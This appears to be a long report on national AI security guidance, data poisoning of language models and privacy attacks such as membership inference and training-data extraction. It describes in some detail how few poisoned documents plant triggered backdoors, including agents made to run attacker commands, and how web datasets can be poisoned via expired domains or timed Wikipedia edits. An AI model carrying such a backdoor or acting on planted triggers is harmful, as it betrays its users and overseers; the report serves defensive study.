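The CSA declines to prescribe controls because AI systems vary so much. It gives system owners a procedure instead:

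1. **Assess the risks.** The bank lists what could go wrong, such as a hidden instruction in an uploaded letter that makes the assistant reveal account details.
2. **Prioritise.** It ranks the risks by level, impact and the resources it has. A leak of account details would come well above a rude reply.
3. **Implement.** It picks controls from the Companion Guide and applies them across the lifecycle.
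4. **Evaluate what remains.** It decides whether to accept the residual risk or reduce it further.

Loh notes that an organisation's existing risk management can cover every step except the implementation of controls, which makes the procedure easy to adopt. But organisations may rely too much on familiar methods when assessing risks they have little evidence about. A bank, for example, has years of records on how often servers fail but very little data on how often a new kind of prompt injection succeeds. The CSA advises organisations to consider assessing AI systems more often than conventional ones, which helps only if each assessment uses new evidence.

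### One control from the Companion Guide

Loh worked through the catalogue for a chatbot that answers questions from a store of official documents. Each control has a number, boxes for "yes", "no" and "not applicable", and a space to describe what the organisation did. The entry for control 4.1.1 looks like this, slightly shortened:

| Control | Yes | No | N/A | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
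| 4.1.1 Monitor inputs for possible attacks and suspicious activities | ✓ | | | A gateway detects and filters prompt injection attacks |

The number identifies control 1 under principle 4.1 (monitor inputs), in stage 4 (operations and maintenance). A reviewer can check that the gateway exists but can't tell from the tick how many attacks it misses.

Loh's example has other layers. Before release, the developers tested the chatbot with ordinary questions, potentially problematic ones and complex ones from its subject area. A system prompt limits what the chatbot may say. The gateway checks for messages meant to get around those limits, and a manager regularly reads the logs for strange answers in case an attack got past both the prompt and the gateway.

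Loh lists the system prompt as the way this chatbot meets control 2.2.3, on hardening the model, although it is the weakest layer. OWASP warns against using the system prompt as a security control in its list of risks, which Wong Onn Chee of its Singapore chapter presented at the meeting where Loh spoke. OWASP has the better argument, because the model reads its system prompt through the same channel as the attacker's text. A stricter reviewer would have ticked "no" for control 2.2.3.

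The log review has a different limit, because the manager reads an answer only after the user has received it. That delay may be tolerable for a chatbot that repeats public documents, but the review would come too late if a bank's assistant had disclosed a customer's debts.

The CSA left AI agents to an addendum, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026).

### Australia's manual

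Australia puts its AI controls in a general security manual, the *Information security manual* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, writes it for chief information security officers and others who run computer systems. ASD labels each control with the types of system it suits, from non-classified systems, including those of private companies, up to TOP SECRET ones.

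The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) revises its *Information security manual* about every three months, so its advice on AI has grown gradually. *September 2025 changes* (2025) recommended a safe file format for AI models, and *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) added a policy on how staff use general-purpose AI. *March 2026 changes* (2026) made the board or executive committee accountable for keeping AI secure, controllable and supervised by humans. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* notes that by June ASD was also treating AI as a participant in software development and as a tool for defenders.

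In ISM-2072, ASD recommends saving models in a file format that does not allow arbitrary code to run. Some formats can hold program instructions alongside the parameters, and a computer may run those instructions as soon as someone opens the file. An attacker can therefore upload a model that works as advertised but also installs malware. The recommendation is one of the easiest to check in any of these national documents.

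If a bank downloads a model to screen for fraud, an auditor only has to look at the file type to check that the format is safe. But a safe format does not protect against a backdoor in the model's parameters.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends keeping a register of AI agents that lists each agent's identifier, owner, business purpose, credentials, tools, permissions and data. If one of a bank's agents began sending customers' details to an unknown address, staff could use the register to find out which credentials to cancel and whom to call. The register would be of little use if a team had set up that agent without telling anyone, which is presumably why the directorate also recommends verifying the register regularly.

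#### Who accepts the remaining risk

Neither EN 304 223 nor Singapore's four steps require a named manager to accept the remaining risk. ASD gives this responsibility to an "authorising officer", normally the organisation's chief information security officer or a delegate. For TOP SECRET systems, the officer is the head of ASD or a delegate.

Before a system goes live, the officer receives its security plans and an assessor's report on whether the controls work. The officer can then approve the system, ask for more work, restrict its functions, set an expiry date for the approval or refuse. The officer might allow the bank's assistant to answer questions about interest rates for six months but deny it access to account records. When the bank buys a service from outside, its own officer, not the supplier, must still decide whether to accept the risk.

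#### Legal force

Organisations are not legally required to follow the manual unless legislation or a direction from a lawful authority compels them. Federal agencies are under more pressure to follow it than private companies. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that a 2026 advisory under the government's protective security framework refers agencies to ASD's recommendations. A private bank could ignore the manual, but it might find that decision hard to justify after a security breach.

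### Japan's technical guidelines

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published its *Guidelines on Technical Measures to Ensure the Security of AI* on 27 March 2026. A subcommittee had begun work in September 2025, and the ministry received 52 submissions on the draft, according to its *Results of the public comment solicitation* (2026). The ministry published the final text and its replies to the comments only in Japanese.

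The ministry gave the subcommittee two examples of threats to work on: attacks that make AI produce malicious outputs, and attacks that shut down systems containing AI. If an attacker shuts down the bank's fraud screen by overloading it, the bank must either hold up all customer messages or let them through unscreened. The bank should choose between these before an attack, because attackers have a good reason to make the screen fail if they know it will then let everything through.

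Businesses worried that the advice could become outdated. The Japan Association of New Economy's *Submission of Comments* (2026) asked for periodic updates and a collection of useful measures and case studies.

Japan's government may influence AI suppliers more through purchasing than through technical advice or legislation. Suppliers can ignore a ministry's advice with little consequence, but they must meet the conditions of a government contract they want to win. Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI contains no penalties for companies. On 12 June 2026 the government approved revised guidelines on how public bodies buy and use generative AI, according to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines*. The guidelines cover high-risk uses, Chief AI Officers and purchasing rules.

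### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists the models, data and other components that make up an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the pieces of code in a program. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) says in its supply chain guidance, published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, that organisations should "require and maintain" both lists, or equivalent documents. The CSA's Guidelines are milder, suggesting that system owners consider evaluating components, for example through a software bill of materials.

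ASD does not impose a format. The bank's list for its assistant might contain these entries:

| Component | What the bank records | When the entry would help |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Name, version and maker | The maker announces a flaw in one version |
| The maker's training data | Sources and known limitations | Researchers find poison in a public dataset |
| Fine-tuning data | Which customer chats, and who prepared them | The bank suspects an employee of altering records |
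| Software libraries | Names and versions | An attacker compromises a library |
| Outside services | The cloud host and what it can access | The host reports a break-in |

The case for keeping such a list is strongest for software. ASD describes a 2024 attack on a published AI library, in which people who installed the library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware too. A company with an up-to-date list could have checked in minutes whether it used the affected version, when it would otherwise have had to search every machine.

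The entry on training data is harder to fill in. ASD advises organisations to choose models whose makers list their data sources, but the bank can't inspect the data behind a model it reaches over the internet. Wong told the Singapore meeting that users of closed language models are "at the mercy" of the vendor for supply chain vulnerabilities. The bank could require the list in its contract, though a large model maker may refuse.

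A complete list can also contain a bad component. ASD recommends checking files against hashes and digital signatures, but notes that these checks only confirm that a file matches its source. If someone poisoned a dataset before its publisher calculated the hash, the check will pass. The list does little to uncover unknown problems, though it speeds up the response once a problem is known.

ASD pairs many of the supply chain risks with a question to ask, such as "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" It also maps the risks to NIST's identifiers where it can.

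### South Korea and India

South Korea's National Intelligence Service signed the Australian supply chain guidance, as did agencies from Singapore, Japan, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. In its own 2023 guidelines on generative AI, the service had already told public bodies not to enter non-public information into tools such as ChatGPT. An official at a public hospital could ask a chatbot to draft a standard appointment letter, for example, but could not paste in a patient's record. This rule prevents leaks through careless use but does not protect a model that the hospital runs itself.

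South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its duties mainly concern transparency, safety and high-impact uses of AI. South Korea also signed the supply chain guidance, but this did not make the advice compulsory for Korean companies.

India's cyber agency, CERT-In, added AI bills of materials to its technical guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines are mainly for government bodies, essential services and software companies.

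CERT-In also has a legal power that goes further than anything in the Singaporean or Australian documents. Under its directions of April 2022, organisations must report certain cyber incidents, including attacks on AI and machine learning systems, within six hours of noticing them. If the bank's Indian branch noticed at 9 a.m. that someone was extracting customers' details through the assistant, it would have to report the attack by 3 p.m.

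The deadline is strict, but it runs only from when somebody notices an incident, and the branch could easily miss a membership inference attack. The duty will therefore probably lead to more reports of break-ins than of attacks on the models themselves.

### How the countries compare

Most of this guidance is voluntary. India's reporting duty is the clearest exception among the five countries, but it applies after an attack and doesn't set a baseline beforehand. Loh's survey of foreign frameworks includes a stricter Chinese draft that set prescriptive requirements for domestic providers of generative AI, including security measures for models and thresholds for filtering harmful content.

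Differences in intended audience have larger practical effects. The joint guidelines of 2023 were mainly for providers, while Singapore's are for system owners and Australia's manual is mostly for organisations that run systems. A bank in Singapore can act on such advice straight away by choosing a different model, logging prompts or limiting what its AI assistant can access, but it cannot retrain a model that belongs to someone else. If only system owners followed the guidance, thousands of them would be working around a flaw that one developer could have reduced for everyone.

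The agencies acknowledge that much of the content is borrowed. The CSA adapted its diagram of threats from OWASP and cites NIST's taxonomy for attacks on machine learning. ASD's supply chain guidance refers readers to the UK's NCSC for wider advice on development. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* in turn lists both Singaporean documents as references. Australia's guidance is more original where it depends on the country's own manual, such as in applying the authorising officer's decision to AI systems.

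Because national guidance documents draw on the same sources, a company that operates in several countries can use one threat model for all of them. Any mistake or omission in those sources, such as the missing entry for theft of model weights in NIST's taxonomy, also carries over into the guidance.

### What joint guidance adds

Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed the 2023 guidelines, which the NCSC prepared with contributions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. Small countries gain the most from this kind of cooperation. Singapore has little power over a model maker in California, but the company will find it harder to dismiss a request that US agencies have also endorsed. The signatories also share the research and drafting, and their companies can ask the same suppliers the same questions.

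Later joint documents are more specialised. They include the supply chain guidance and advice on securing AI data (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). India did not sign the 2023 guidelines or the supply chain guidance, but CERT-In's interest in AI bills of materials shows that a country can arrive at similar advice without signing.

Signing joint guidance takes an agency little effort and commits its country to very little. Governments that must agree on a shared text can't use it to specify which official accepts a risk, which public contracts depend on it or how soon a company must report an attack, because the answers differ between countries. Each country can settle these points in its own documents, which it can also update faster. ASD, for example, added its agent register in a routine quarterly update without needing another government's agreement.

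## Data poisoning and the controls against it

Poisoning is a good test of a standard organised by lifecycle phase, because the attack happens in one phase and the damage appears in another. An attacker might poison a web page that the maker of the bank's language model then collects as training data. Only the maker has a chance to catch this during development, but the bank's customers may be the first to notice the effect, a year or more later. The maker then needs records good enough to trace the problem back to the page.

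### Getting into the training data

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) checked whether an outsider could do so in practice.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images would raise storage, privacy and copyright problems. Each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the publisher made the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys them controls what the developer downloads from them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets that each list hundreds of millions.

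The researchers found a similar weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a known schedule. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the copy, even if editors reverse it within the hour. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower. The researchers made no edits themselves and knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

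### The 2025 study: 250 documents

Researchers then usually measured poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a large model, an attacker would have to write an enormous amount of text to reach even that share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share was the right measure. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

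The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through its training data. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, as is usual. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict, as random words are. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a clear success.

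The attack failed at every size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, where the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The table shows how small a share of the training text 250 documents make up, at about 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words) each.

| Model size | Training text | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
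| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Under the old assumption of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison the largest model. A likely reason for the difference is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the extra clean text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for a different attack, in which poisoned data makes a model reveal its fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned samples, the rate of near-verbatim leaks barely changed when the researchers used four times as much data. The bank therefore can't expect to dilute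 a few poisoned chats by fine-tuning on more chats.

#### What the study left open

Souly and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters and planted only narrow behaviours. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

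Anthropic reports that more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, have proved harder to induce through poisoning than gibberish output. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the defender can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned documents. The defender has this advantage only if it has kept the data or a good record of it.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

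The strongest follow-up so far addresses both main gaps, harmful behaviour and later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker.

The poison made up 0.1% of the training text. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was something that occurs in ordinary user requests. The success rate was 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 0.6 billion. A rare trigger, which an attacker would have to plant in material the agent reads, worked on only 10.5% of requests in the largest model. These figures slightly overstate the attack's reliability, because Hu and colleagues counted a success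 if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 documents in their main experiments. When they cut the number to 2,500, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of requests, but that result comes from a single training run. They did not show that 250 documents are enough to plant something harmful.

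It is also unclear whether larger models are generally more at risk. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They biased models towards one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The results may differ because the two teams planted different behaviours. Clean conversations can correct a general preference, but they are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, so they would do little to remove the backdoor. This is only a guess, because the teams also used different models and training data.

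### What EN 304 223 requires for training data

ETSI requires developers to record where public training data came from and how they used it in the model, as a precaution against poisoning discovered only after training (5.2.4-2). The record should contain "at a minimum" the source, such as the page's URL, and the date and time of collection (5.2.4-2.1).

ETSI only recommends these details, despite the word "minimum". A developer could arguably meet the requirement by writing "public web pages, collected in autumn 2025, used for pre-training", but nobody could use that entry to look up a particular page.

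Three other provisions bear on poisoning:

- **Checks on data.** Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians shall check and sanitise data as far as their access allows. They shall repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning (5.2.1-4.1). ETSI doesn't specify the checks.
- **Hashes of released components.** The hashes that developers have to publish (5.2.4-1.2) reveal a swapped model file, but a model trained on poisoned pages has a perfectly valid hash.
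- **A known good state.** ETSI's recommendation to be able to restore one (5.2.1-3.1) is harder to follow after poisoning than it sounds. If the maker collected the poisoned page two versions ago, the bank's backup of last month's model contains the same backdoor.

### What the 2025 joint guidance adds

*AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), guidance from six agencies in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, goes into more detail. The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced it on 22 May 2025, five months before Souly and colleagues published their study. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that use AI systems, though much of the advice is for whoever compiles a dataset or trains a model.

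The agencies recommend recording where data came from in a signed database that lets people add entries but not change old ones. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails. This protects data after collection, for instance from a dishonest employee.

For datasets that are lists of web addresses, the agencies adopted the defence that Carlini and colleagues had proposed. The publisher attaches a hash of each item's contents to the list. Developers recalculate the hash when they download the item and discard it if the hashes differ. Publishers should also periodically check the pages for changes.

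A bank that buys a finished model can't do any of this itself. The agencies therefore advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the model's maker knows of no compromised data in its training set. A maker could honestly sign this without ever checking for poisoned data, so the bank should also ask how the maker filters its data and how well the filters performed in tests.

Two pieces of the agencies' advice fit poorly with later evidence. The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples when there are only a few. But in the 2025 study, the largest models had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and were no safer. The agencies also say that an abrupt change in a model's performance is more likely to indicate an attack, while a gradual change is more likely to indicate ordinary data drift. Looking for abrupt changes may catch crude poisoning,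 but a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears does not affect routine measurements.

### A poisoned page, reported a year later

Suppose a publisher adds a page about mortgages to a dataset on 1 September 2025. The maker of the bank's model downloads the page on 12 November. A year later, a security researcher reports that the page had contained poisoned text since October 2025.

If the maker followed ETSI's recommendation, it can search its records for the URL and find that it downloaded the data on 12 November, after the change, so it very probably trained on the poisoned text. Its record of how it used the data should show which models are affected, so it can test them for the reported behaviour and warn the bank. If the records had shown a download on 12 September, the maker could have set the report aside.

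This only works because the researcher knew when the page changed. Often nobody will know, particularly if the attacker has since restored the original text. The maker could also have recorded the wrong date. If it had copied the date from the publisher's entry, it would have recorded 1 September, when the page was still clean, and wrongly concluded that its models were safe.

If the publisher had recorded a hash of the page's contents on 1 September, the maker's check on 12 November would have failed and the page would not have entered the training data. If the maker had recorded its own hash at download, it could compare that with a hash of the text the researcher found. A match would prove that the maker had collected exactly that version, but a mismatch would prove much less, since changing a single character changes the hash.

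| What the maker recorded | What it can establish a year later |
|---|---|
| "Public web pages, autumn 2025" | Nothing about this page |
| URL | That it collected the page, but not which version |
| URL and download date | Whether it collected the page after the change, if someone knows when that was |
| URL, date and its own hash | Whether it collected exactly the reported version, if someone kept a copy |
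| A full copy of the page | What the text said |

EN 304 223 has no provision for hashing training pages, which is surprising because it requires hashes for released model components. However, rejecting all data whose hash has changed can discard much harmless data. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images first downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. A developer that records hashes without rejecting mismatches keeps these images, but also keeps any that were poisoned.

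Hashes help even less with a general web crawl, because no trusted person has checked the pages beforehand and the text may already be poisoned when the crawler first visits. The joint guidance notes that crawls have no original version to compare against. It suggests trusting information only when it appears on many sites, and advises organisations that can't vet crawled data to avoid it for now.

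The URL is also weaker evidence when visitors can add text to a page, because a reputable address doesn't show who wrote a poisoned sentence. Graf and colleagues simulated such additions and estimated that they could reach the training data through about 0.13% of crawled pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large open dataset. They suggest comparing copies of the same page over time and treating newly added visitor text as riskier, which requires developers to keep dates and old copies.

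### Which controls prevent, detect or help afterwards

ISO/IEC 27090 covers poisoning as well, but as guidance, so the table compares EN 304 223 with the joint guidance.

| Control | Where it appears | Main effect | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's hash, checked at download | Joint guidance | Prevents | Pages that were poisoned from the start |
| Signed database of training data | Joint guidance | Prevents later tampering | Poison collected from outside |
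| Checks and sanitisation | Both; "shall" in EN 304 223 | Prevents some poisoning | Poison that reads like ordinary text |
| Hashes of released components | EN 304 223, "shall" | Prevents a swapped model file | A genuine model with a backdoor |
| Security testing before release | Both; "shall" in EN 304 223 | Detects | Triggers the testers don't try |
| Monitoring of the live system | Both; log analysis is "should" in EN 304 223 | Detects | A backdoor that nobody has triggered |
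| Records of data sources | Both; URL and date are "should" in EN 304 223 | Helps afterwards | Pages with an unknown history |
| Known good state | EN 304 223, "should" | Helps afterwards | Poison that is also in the older version |

Filters need to be more thorough in light of the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, whose attack needed 250 poisoned documents. If an attacker places 25,000 poisoned documents on the web and a filter removes 99% of them, 250 remain. Filters are still worth having because they make the attacker do far more work, but a developer can't assume that filtered data is clean.

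Detection in a finished model is also unreliable. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tests a method for auditing fine-tuned models without a report to start from. Over three rounds, the method identified the correct poisoned task in 53 to 56 of 108 poisoned models and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean ones. It did worst on the models with the least poison, detecting about a third of them. An audit like this is a useful extra check, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe.

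EN 304 223 is therefore most useful after somebody has reported an attack, and then only if the developer has followed the recommendation on URLs and dates. A buyer could make that recommendation binding by writing it into the contract.

The bank can also limit the damage without knowing whether its model is poisoned. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's permissions and checking its actions before they run, because a backdoor can do harm only through the agent's actions. The same controls help if an attacker poisons an agent's stored memory instead of its training data.

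## Privacy attacks and ISO/IEC 27091

The finished assistant can also leak the customer chats that the bank used to fine-tune it. Unlike a poisoner, who changes what a model learns, a privacy attacker only studies the model's answers. The attacker may try membership inference, model inversion, or training-data extraction, which aims to recover the text of the chats.

### How membership inference works

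A model usually predicts a document from its training data slightly better than a similar document that was not in that data. An attacker who has a chat, such as a leaked transcript, can look for signs that the bank trained on it by running it through the model and checking how much probability the model gives each word.

A high score proves little on its own, because any model can easily predict polite, formulaic text. Attackers therefore compare the score with that of a *reference model*, which they train in a similar way but without the chat. The figures in this table are invented.

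| Chat | Average probability per word, bank's model | Same, reference model | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about opening hours | 62% | 61% | The text is easy for any model |
| A customer explaining missed loan payments | 31% | 22% | The chat was in the training data |

Shokri and colleagues established the attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017). They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target model, using data they chose, so they knew which records had been used to train each one. They then used the shadow models to train a classifier to recognise how a model behaves on its training data. In 2018 Yeom and colleagues used only the target model's error on the record being tested, which takes much less computation.

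The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and others published in 2022, is still one of the strongest. The attacker trains tens or hundreds of reference models, some with the record and some without, and works out which group the target model resembles more. The main obstacle is cost, since training even one large language model is expensive.

### Why false positives matter so much

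Suppose an attacker holds 10,000 customer chats, of which 200 were in the bank's fine-tuning data, and can choose between two attacks.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (share of members it finds) | 60% | 10% |
| False-positive rate (share of non-members it wrongly flags) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chats flagged correctly | 120 | 20 |
| Chats flagged wrongly | 980 | About 10 |
| Chance that a flagged chat was in the data | 11% | 67% |

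Attack A finds six times as many members as Attack B, but its list contains too many errors to act on. Attack B does more harm to the people it exposes because its identifications are usually correct. Researchers therefore judge attacks by the true-positive rate (TPR) at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% or less.

They also report the *AUC*, which is the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. An attack can have an AUC well above 0.5 and still be unable to identify anyone with confidence.

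### Results on language models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA properly, despite the computation it requires. They trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and used 128 reference models in most of their attacks. When a model saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size and was 0.553 for the largest model, barely better than guessing.

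The attack was much stronger when the model had trained on the same data repeatedly. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand chats will often make several passes through them, so the bank's fine-tuning probably carries more risk than the model maker's training.

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 on large models, but many compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with documents written afterwards. An attack can separate those two groups by detecting newer topics and vocabulary. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched the two groups on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could, then ran 18 attacks on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of the simplest attacks had the best average AUC, 0.68. It compares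 the model's predictions with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

The cleanest experiment is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026). They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. They then repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developers publish its data and training recipe. The reference model came from the developers' own run, which otherwise used the same data.

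With this ideal reference, which no real attacker would have, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 for new documents that the model saw once. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it found only 3.8% of them. If one in 500 candidate documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would have been false alarms.

The number of copies affected the rates, as the results for scientific papers show. These rates are rough because the researchers had only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one.

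| Copies in the training data | Papers found at a 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of document, the attack found 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site, compared with 5.5% of scientific papers. This is less reassuring for a bank, whose customer chats are also short and formulaic. Across all document types, however, the rate fell from 16.5% to 8.2% when the attack used a reference model that an attacker could realistically train.

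An attacker can also pool weak evidence. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, and 14 were needed with the more realistic reference. Someone with a batch of leaked chats might therefore establish that the bank had trained on the batch without being sure about any one customer. The test needs comparable chats that are known not to be in the training data. Without them, the attacker may detect only that the model was trained on similar text. Training also made held-back scientific papers easier for the model to predict, and this gain was larger than the extra gain for papers in the training data.

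*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the attack's precision drops substantially when developers guard against overfitting and only a realistic minority of the tested records come from the training data. The attack's scores remain useful for ranking records by risk, which is what a developer needs when checking its own model.

### Extracting text and inverting models

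Extraction does more obvious damage, because the attacker does not need to have the text already. Carlini and others showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could reproduce passages of its training data, including people's contact details. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers report recovering two entire books near-verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model. They do not claim that this model memorises more than its competitors in general.

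Famous books probably appear many times in training data, in full or in quotations, while a customer's chat may appear once. Recovering the books is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could recover the chat. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* found that an attacker who can also poison the fine-tuning data has a better chance of recovering such a chat.

A test that looks only for exact copies will miss some leaks. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how likely three sizes of Llama 2 were to reproduce passages from novels, allowing up to five small edits. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the probability was zero for an exact copy but 86% for a near-copy. Larger models generally carried more risk. A bank that searched its assistant's answers for exact matches with customer chats could miss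 a reply that differed by one word but still contained the account number.

A developer also has to test for extraction and membership inference separately. Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 texts LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data were in it. Yet an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of them. Limiting queries would help against extraction, but membership inference may need only one query per chat.

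In a model inversion attack on a classifier, the attacker keeps adjusting an input until the model is as confident as possible that it belongs to a certain class. Against the bank's fraud screen, this would produce something like a typical fraudulent message, which would not harm anyone's privacy. If the bank had a model that recognised customers by voice, each class would be one person, and the result could resemble that person's voice.

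### Differential privacy, the defence with a proof

The bank could hide its model's word probabilities, limit queries and avoid overfitting, but a new attack might get around all three. *Differential privacy* has a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack on the trained model, including future ones.

Take two training sets that are identical except that one contains a certain chat. A training method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible finished models:

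P(model in S, with the chat) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the chat) + δ

The same must hold with the two training sets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far one chat can shift the odds, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR, and the probability on the right is its FPR:

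TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With an FPR of 1% and δ near zero, the formula gives these limits:

| ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | No useful limit (the formula gives 2,981%) |

The limit reaches 100% at an ε of about 4.6, so at this FPR the proof guarantees nothing useful for a model with an ε of 8. Such a model may still resist every known attack, because the noise added during training makes attacks harder.

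The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the bank protects each chat with an ε of 1, a customer with five chats in the data has a guarantee of only ε = 5, which is useless at a 1% FPR. To protect the customer, the bank would have to treat all of their chats as one record.

#### What it costs

In the usual method, the developer computes how each record would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds random noise to the total and then updates the model. The shrinking reduces what the model learns from unusual records, and the noise makes what it learns from all records less precise. Because the noise must be large enough to mask the largest change a single record could make, it affects a model trained on a thousand records far more than one trained on a million. The bank has a few years of chats about a narrow subject, so its model would lose more accuracy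 than one trained on the whole web.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with 1 billion parameters, was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google reported an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which caps an attack's TPR at about 7.4% for an FPR of 1%. It also reported that the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That is a large loss of performance for a general assistant, but it may be acceptable for a narrow task.

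A bank could protect its customers' privacy with less loss of accuracy in its fraud screen by using PATE, a method that combines private and public data. The bank would split its customers' messages among, say, 50 small classifiers. The classifiers would vote on labels for a set of public messages, with noise added to the vote, and the bank would train the final screen only on the public messages and their labels. Each private message could influence only one of the 50 votes.

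### ISO/IEC 27091

ISO/IEC 27091 is the companion to ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats. It covers privacy risk throughout the life of an AI system, and ISO intends it for companies, public bodies and non-profit organisations of any size that develop or use AI. The draft was 31 pages long.

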